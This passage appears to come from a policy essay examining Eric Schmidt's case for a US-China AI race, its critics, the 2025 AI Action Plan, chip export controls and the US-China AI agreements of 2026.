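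Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). This does not apply directly to Schmidt's essay, which describes a contest over platforms, chips and military power and does not discuss superintelligence. Companies were also not the only promoters. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, finds that the framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a security matter because it has both civilian and military uses.

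Other critics have focused on the commission's language. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024) treats the *Final Report* as a leading example of the tensions around AI nationalism and argues that the arms-race story repeats older Western fears of being overrun or controlled by China. The commissioners did say that they objected to China's government, which answers part of this criticism, but they could still have drawn on an inherited image without intending to. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* is less careful. It says the report declared an AI arms race, but the passage it quotes as proof is a warning that the United States would probably lose its technological lead to China.

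### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration made the race official policy in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. According to its first line, the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) quoted President Trump calling America "the country that started the AI race".

Parts of the plan resemble the commission's programme, such as faster government purchasing of AI, especially by the Pentagon. Its proposals to remove regulatory barriers and discourage states from regulating AI have other origins. The commission had wanted more testing and more oversight of the government's own systems, while the industry had pressed for lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how thoroughly AI companies adopted national security language in their submissions on the plan. OpenAI, for example,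 warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Lawfare, the same argument was a large part of why Trump had already scrapped Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

The plan also changed what winning meant. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from guarding American technology to exporting the whole "American AI technology stack", from chips to models. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Schmidt's essay makes a similar argument, that a country gains power over others that depend on its platforms, but nothing in these accounts shows that the plan drew on it.

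### What would have happened anyway

Much of this policy has a simpler explanation than the commission's influence. China announced its ambitions in 2017, and Washington was restricting Chinese access to chip technology before the commission existed. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how the Obama administration blocked a Chinese fund from buying the American assets of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, and how Trump continued to resist such purchases. Chinese buyers had been unable to get the most advanced lithography machines since 2019. According to Electronic Design, a White House science council recommended heavy research spending and, with allies, stricter export controls on chips in early 2017. The commission's report paired promotion and protection in the same way four years later.

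This accounts well for the general direction of policy, but less well for details such as why so many clauses drafted by one commission became law. The two explanations also overlap. Northrop had the impression that China's stated goals had strongly influenced Schmidt. If so, the 2017 plan affected Washington partly through people like him. He had also served on Obama's science council. The commission probably sped up and organised a shift already under way. It probably mattered most where it supplied finished text, and least in the decision to seek the largest possible lead in chips.

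### Who stood to gain

Schmidt was advising the government to spend more on an industry in which he had large investments. Northrop reported in 2022 that he still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock. He chaired Sandbox AQ, an AI company spun out of Alphabet, and had invested in Abacus.AI, another AI company. He also sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which had won a $1.5 million Air Force contract the year before. He and the investor Peter Thiel had given start-up grants to America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investor in critical technologies. Its chief executive was Gilman Louie, another commissioner. The fund said neither donor had a role in its investment decisions.

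Complaints about Schmidt's position dated back to his time on the Defense Innovation Board. ProPublica reported that Roma Laster, the official who policed conflicts of interest there, objected after Schmidt asked a briefer whether a project that used Amazon's cloud had considered another provider. She worried that he was hinting at Google. Schmidt declined to comment on the story.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the AI commission for its records and obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents, so some of the commission's disclosures were forced. John Davisson, who directed the group's litigation, accepted that government should take advice from industry, but objected that industry had been "steering the ship" and that too much federal AI policy rested with one person who had a stake in it.

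Schmidt's spokespeople rejected the charge, saying he had answered calls to serve from three presidents and that his charitable work complied with all legal and ethical rules. An SCSP spokesperson said the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts, would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict, and left the decisions to Congress and the executive branch. On the White House salaries, Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 organisations that had pooled money to help a "chronically underfunded" office.

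Northrop found no evidence that the government had favoured Google or any company in which Schmidt had invested. That addresses the accusation of steering contracts, but not the broader one that a large rise in federal AI spending would help the whole industry, including his holdings. Recusal cannot remove such a general interest, so the only real safeguards are disclosure and advisers with no stake in the industry.

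## Where Schmidt and his critics disagree, and what has happened since

Schmidt's critics mostly accept that AI adds to national power, but they object to treating AI as a contest that one country wins. Since 2022 the argument has shifted towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. Schmidt addressed that subject in 2025, and his critics now quote him on the dangers of racing.

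### The case against racing

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung explain at length, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, why they doubt that China is racing, at least towards superintelligence. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and little in Beijing's public conduct suggests that it is trying to get there before the Americans. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip sales to China. The evidence on China covers only its public conduct, and they also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

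Chinese developers do compete hard, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. These axes include efficiency, which means getting more out of limited computing power, and adoption, which means using AI across the economy.

Even if China is not racing the United States now, talk of a race could start one, because neither government can know the other's intentions. China might be content with cheap, useful models until it became convinced that the Americans were close to a decisive advantage. Holding back would then look reckless, and Americans could cite China's response as proof that they had been right.

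Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. The plainest is that the United States might lose it.

A race could also lead to war. Faster military automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Governments can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they would win. If one seemed about to pull decisively ahead, the other might attack first. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips. The three writers concede that much of this is uncertain. Neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

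Schmidt's critics worry most that people will lose control of the technology. Building very capable AI is faster and easier without making it safe, so a race rewards developers who skip the safety work. A race also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. And if any one of several parties can take a reckless step, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious of them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right, because the United States could slow down near the end of the race without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China doesn't attack first and the United States then chooses to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

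Their own proposals are fairly modest. They doubt that a worldwide moratorium would last, because better algorithms should eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research and in publishing safety methods even if no other country cooperates. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It would have gained nothing from a Soviet nuclear accident, just as neither the United States nor China would gain from the other losing control of its AI.

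### Why a lead might matter anyway

The best reply in Schmidt's work holds whether or not China wants superintelligence. His essay treats AI as a source of power through platforms that other countries come to rely on, and China's emphasis on cheap, widely used AI makes it a stronger rival in building them. Schmidt seems to agree. *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), an item from the state-owned China Daily (中国日报), reports that at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco on 22 October 2026, he credited China with advantages in cost and speed of deployment and predicted that most countries would use Chinese models.

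The critics are therefore probably right that China has been pursuing a different goal from the one Schmidt described, but that gives him no reason to stop worrying about the competition he described.

Open models complicate his argument. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. A company can run such a model on its own machines without sending data to China, and Beijing cannot switch that copy off in a crisis. The company may still want the next version, and its copy reflects the developers' choices, but this gives China less leverage than Schmidt feared in 2022. His complaint has changed accordingly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) that he liked having a real competitor but disliked China's focus on open AI, because it puts the technology largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else.

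US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's security argument for an American technological lead also doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

Neither argument addresses the fear of losing control of AI. A country could in principle pursue cheaper chips and popular platforms while moving slowly on the riskiest systems, but the same few American companies work on both, and they use their most capable models to sell their commercial products. A government that tells these companies to stay ahead will find it hard to limit that instruction to the safe work.

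### Is China overtaking the United States?

Schmidt has been estimating the gap for almost a decade, and his figures do not form a steady trend:

| When | Schmidt's estimate |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China would be ahead by 2025 |
| 2021 | China was one or two years behind |
| 2022 | China could overtake within a decade |
| 2025 | China was one or two years behind |
| May 2026 | China was less than six months behind |
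| October 2026 | China was about six months behind |

In 2017 Schmidt repeated Beijing's own timetable and urged Americans to believe it. That timetable was wrong by his later estimates, which had the United States still ahead in 2025. The 2025 estimate is his own recollection a year later, as IT之家 reported it. Together, the figures for 2021 and 2025 imply that China kept pace for four years without gaining, then closed most of the gap in the next year. He described the remaining gap as a matter of nanoseconds in his world.

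Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Schmidt's estimate of six months falls within that range, but his account of a sudden narrowing fits the data less well. His earlier estimates probably overstated the American lead. Comparisons like Epoch's rely on models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that the laboratories haven't released.

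The gaps in chips and investment are wider. In November 2026, Bessent guessed that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", although he was defending the administration's policy at the time. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China, and predate the latest rise in spending.

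So far the evidence shows China following closely without passing, and a country can stay six months behind indefinitely. The commission's 2021 forecast, which Schmidt repeated a year later, has until the early 2030s to come true. But a short lag matters a good deal for the policy he recommended, because if rivals can reproduce a new model within months, a lead in models is short-lived, and any lasting advantage has to come from chips, customers or the ability to keep moving faster.

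### Can export controls hold a lead?

Schmidt now doubts that limits on chip exports can hold back China's AI models. IT之家 confirmed that a widely shared video of him was genuine and dated it to an SCSP event in May 2026. According to its report, he said that he and others in government had worked very hard to restrict AI chips going to China, and that the policy had seemed to work but was starting to fail. He said Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and had used software to get around delays and design problems. The Ukrainian news site ZN.ua (*«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*) also reports him saying that China was half a year behind despite the export limits.

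This is a notable admission from someone who led the commission that recommended tighter controls. Still, the controls limit computing power directly and models only indirectly. A company short of chips may train one excellent model but struggle to serve it to millions of customers or run enough experiments for the next one. So China could be months behind in models while being years behind in chips. The controls may also have encouraged some of the efficiency that now worries Schmidt, since developers who can't buy more chips have a strong reason to use fewer. It is hard to know how far ahead Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy chips freely.

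American policy has also moved away from seeking the largest possible lead. By late 2026 Chinese buyers could obtain licences for Nvidia's H200, an improvement on the H100 that the 2022 rules had barred. Bessent described the H200 as Nvidia's second tier. This policy is close to the older "sliding scale" that Sullivan had publicly abandoned.

Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent linked to their effort to build a domestic chip industry. Buyers may find Chinese chips good enough, or they may be accepting worse ones for now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In the second case, China is applying Schmidt's argument about dangerous dependence to its reliance on the United States.

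Chinese companies could also get American computing power by renting it in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the aim is to restrict remote access to advanced chips and servers. Four days later Bessent said the government had curtailed such access, but it was far too early to tell. If the rule works, a gap in the controls may turn out to explain some of what Schmidt took for their failure.

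### Can rivals compete and still agree limits?

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commission and Schmidt had sought very nearly the same pledge, but from Russia as well. Rendall and colleagues are wary of relying on such assurances because the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as the "dead hand", and a weaker nuclear power that feared a surprise attack might be tempted to do the same.

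The two governments went further in 2026, this time on AI in general. At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks left out chip export controls. Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

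The official texts match almost word for word, except that the governments could not agree on a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Schmidt proposed in 2022 that talks start by working towards a shared vocabulary, which the two governments evidently have not yet reached.

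Bessent told an American audience on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Rendall and colleagues recommend something similar, and such an exchange would be relevant to the danger they fear most. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The critics had predicted that the lead would be used as a reason to hold back on safety.

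After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, which he described in two ways. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the second, narrower version, an officer could approve an attack and leave a machine to choose every target. The wording of the agreement might settle which description is right, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work.

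Russia joined the United States and China in Shenzhen in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, reported no arms-control commitments. China's promise to talk still has some value, because it has long resisted formal nuclear discussions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

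Schmidt's view that rivals can talk while they compete has held up reasonably well. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". But the two sides have so far agreed only on things that slow neither of them down. The main disagreement between Schmidt and his critics is over whether the two sides would accept a limit that did slow them down, and nobody has tested that yet.

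### How Schmidt's position has moved

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It addresses the 2022 essay's largest omission, the possibility that a country might lose control of its own AI. The three warned that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control", and Rendall and colleagues quote this passage to support their own argument. The three also opposed a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because they expected China to respond.

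They proposed deterrence instead. If one country made a bid for sole dominance, its rivals could sabotage the project, first by hacking and, in the extreme, by attacking data centres. Because every country would know this, none should try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rest of the strategy is more familiar from the commission's work. It calls for keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and for making more chips at home.

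Other analysts doubt that sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over research that looked harmless. They do think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. By then there might be little time to talk. Threatening sabotage deters a rival only if the rival believes the threat, and a believable threat adds another way for the two countries to start a war by accident.

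That August, Schmidt raised a different worry. In a *New York Times* essay, he and the researcher Selina Xu argued that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI and that the United States could fall behind China, which was concentrating on using existing technology. He had accepted much of the critics' account of China's aims, but treated it as a new reason to compete. His argument is also a correction to the rhetoric of a race to superintelligence, since a country can get there first and still do badly if its businesses and public services make little use of AI.

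By October 2026, according to China Daily (中国日报), Schmidt was saying that the AI competition was not a zero-sum game, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two countries should work together through rational dialogue. This is very different from the position he took in his article with Graham Allison, though not entirely new for him, since he had long opposed a full break with China. The newspaper paraphrased him in a few lines, and Chinese state media have an obvious interest in such statements from a former American official, so the emphasis may be theirs.

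The larger change may be in what Schmidt is willing to accept. He now says that most countries will probably use Chinese models and that the competition is not zero-sum. But if most countries do use Chinese models, the United States will have lost the platform competition he cared about most in 2022. It is hard to see how he can hold both views without giving up part of the essay's argument.
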